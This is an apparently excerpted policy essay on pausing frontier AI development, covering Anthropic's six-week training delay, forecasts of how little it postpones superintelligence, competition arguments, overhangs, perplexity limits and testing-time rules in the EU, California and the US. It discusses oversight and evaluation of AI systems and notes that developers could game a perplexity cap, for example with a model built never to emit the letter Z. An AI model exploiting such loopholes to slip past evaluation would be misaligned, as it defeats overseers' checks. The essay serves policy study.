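The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. When the training run starts in January, it can use what researchers discovered in the meantime, so the model arrives later but should also be better. The lab's main loss is that its researchers use the older model for six more weeks. As a simplified estimate, if the new model would have made research 5% faster, the lab loses about 5% of 42 days' progress, or two days.

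Amodei wrote that the continuing research would offset "some (but far from all)" of the delay, while Lifland's estimate implies that it would offset about 94%. They may be measuring different delays, because the next model's release could be pushed back by almost six weeks while the date when AI becomes dangerous barely changes.

A waiting period has a larger effect in these forecasts because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

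| Brake | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. The delay can exceed the wait because slower research delays the next model, which slows later research. But researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates even a 60-day wait would add only about four months.

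Both sets of estimates depend on one forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The model's forecasts can also change quickly. In August, the most bullish forecaster on the team gave even odds of AI surpassing the best human AI researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027, mainly because of METR's new estimate of progress at Anthropic. Because the forecasts can move by a year or more in three months, the estimates are not accurate to the day. It is safer to conclude from them only that a six-week training delay, by itself, postpones dangerous AI very little.

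The delay can still be useful, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve safety in the meantime. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from developing capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In six weeks, 100 people can do as much work on those problems as one person could in roughly 12 years. The value of the delay depends much more on what they achieve than on the two or three days.

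### The competition argument

Labs often explain why they do not slow down further by pointing to their rivals. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading labs are close together, so one that slows down alone will soon fall behind.
2. Its rivals will not slow down in response.
3. The world is no safer if a less careful lab takes the lead.
4. A careful lab should therefore slow down substantially only if the others do too.

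In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that relies on the first two premises. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

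The signatories know the pressure firsthand, and some of them run the companies that would have to slow down. But the argument also suits them, because it puts the responsibility on governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The first premise is partly right. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it if its next model came out six weeks late. But if the AI Futures estimate is right, the lab would lose only a few days of underlying progress. Its sales could suffer in the meantime, but it would not fall permanently behind. A short delay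 that does little to postpone danger also does little to weaken the lab's competitive position, so competition is a poor reason to refuse one.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI appeared to support Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. OpenAI shelved a model that month but released another in November. It replied to the employees' statement that the world may need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

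The third premise is the weakest, because every lab can believe that it is the careful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic thereby encourages both a race toward better safety practices and a race toward superintelligence. He also considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

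How much the labs need an outside authority depends on what each would gain by racing while the other slows down. Suppose each of two labs scores the outcomes as 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so only an enforced rule can stop them. Now suppose each lab fears its own models enough to score racing alone as only a 2. Slowing down is then the best choice for a lab that trusts the other to do the same. These labs need a reliable way to check on each other, but not much punishment. If the signatories mean what they say about the danger, they are closer to the second case.

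### Rivals abroad

A rule that binds only American labs leaves China free to continue. According to Amodei, the American lead over Chinese models is rarely longer than 6 to 12 months. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep that lead, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for one as fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

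This objection is strong against a slowdown of several years by the United States alone, but weak against a few more weeks of testing. A 30-day hold on each release would shorten a six-month lead by a sixth. The loss would not grow with each model, as long as labs kept developing during the holds. The United States can also protect its lead in other ways, such as restricting sales of advanced chips.

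Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Much of the plan concerns verification because the two countries do not trust each other.

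### Benefits lost and progress stored up

Slower development also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels this objection personally. IFP, a think tank, lists faster economic growth and new cures among these benefits. It recommends slowing down only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, and then moving resources to work such as running existing models for more people and developing new uses for them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be, but supports preparing now.

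How much is lost by slowing down depends on what is delayed. Delaying a release keeps customers from using the new model, although they can still use the old one. Delaying a model's use in capabilities research takes nothing from customers directly, so it is probably the way to gain a few weeks of testing with the least loss to society.

A slowdown can also store up progress and release it later, which researchers call an overhang. Around the time of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would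 agree not to go below a certain value.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that labs could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump once the limit was lifted, or if one lab broke it. Developers could also manipulate the measure. For example, a model built never to produce the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

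An overhang makes evaluation especially difficult. Suppose a lab improves its methods for six months without training a new model, then applies all the improvements to the next one. The evaluators have had time to prepare, but they face one large jump in capability instead of several small ones. Results from earlier models become a worse guide to the new model, which is also more likely to cross a warning level and the dangerous level above it in a single step. The lab can avoid much of this problem by training intermediate models during the slowdown and using them only for testing.

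### Rules that reserve time for testing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a minimum testing time. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluators adequate time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. They also agree to release a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. A company that needs the remaining test results to make that judgment should therefore delay the release, but it decides for itself whether it needs them.

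The code sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A company can skip independent outside evaluation of such a model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable quick benchmarks and the company knows of no difference that would increase the risk. New frontier models should rarely meet these conditions, since labs build them to score higher.

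California's SB 53 does not set a minimum testing time. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while letting government bodies check their claims. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on catastrophic risks when it releases a frontier model. It can release the model before testing is finished if its framework allows this and it tells the truth. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less testing, since one that promises eight weeks of tests has to carry them out.

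The United States also has a voluntary federal framework, which President Trump called for in a June 2026 executive order. It would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 business days, close to the European figure, but it is a maximum, whereas the European code sets a minimum. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can in principle release a model before the government has finished testing it.

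In practice, the government has other ways to stop a release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Developers can't plan their testing around such a power because they don't know in advance what evidence will satisfy the government.

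Amodei's proposed law would apply earlier in development. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or public release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Of these proposals and existing rules, only his and annawang's would legally require a fixed wait before a model could help build the next one.

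### More evaluators or more time

Critics of a pause can fairly say that it achieves little if nobody uses it to evaluate anything. Hiring more evaluators has limits of its own, because it raises throughput but reduces latency only where they can divide the work. The company that develops a version every 5 weeks and needs 8 weeks to evaluate it has these options:

| Change | Is every version evaluated? | When does the result arrive? |
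|---|---|---|
| Hire a second team | Yes | 3 weeks after the next version replaces it |
| Develop a version only every 8 weeks | Yes | Just as the next version replaces it |
| Hire a second team and hold each release for 8 weeks | Yes | Before anyone outside uses it |
| Develop a version only every 8 weeks and hold each release for 8 weeks | Yes | Before anyone outside uses it |

Holding a release until its evaluation is finished is the only way to get the result before customers use the product. To do this for every version, the company must also hire a second evaluation team or slow development. A second team is the better choice if the company can find the people, because it can then keep releasing every 5 weeks. Finding them is hard for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the same experts are in demand to build models and their safeguards.

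Moving staff from development to evaluation slows the growth of the backlog, (a − c)t, by both lowering a, the rate at which models arrive, and raising c, the rate at which evaluators complete them. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people may have some of this effect, although many of them will work on security or alignment and may never evaluate a model.

Extra time helps more than extra people when one step has to follow another. A lab has to build a hard test before running it, and may need to see how a model fails before designing the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait includes ten business days. METR had the same amount of time with Mythos 5.1 and ran three tasks. Twice as many testers could run more tasks in that time, but they would still struggle to invent and check a new method.

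A lab that delays a model should say in advance which evaluations it will complete before resuming. BaFin, the German regulator, linked the easing of N26's growth cap to the bank's progress on its controls. Anthropic has similarly promised to extend its delay if progress is unsatisfactory, but it will judge that progress itself. It has also begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. If Anthropic published its conditions before January, those evaluators could report whether it had met them.
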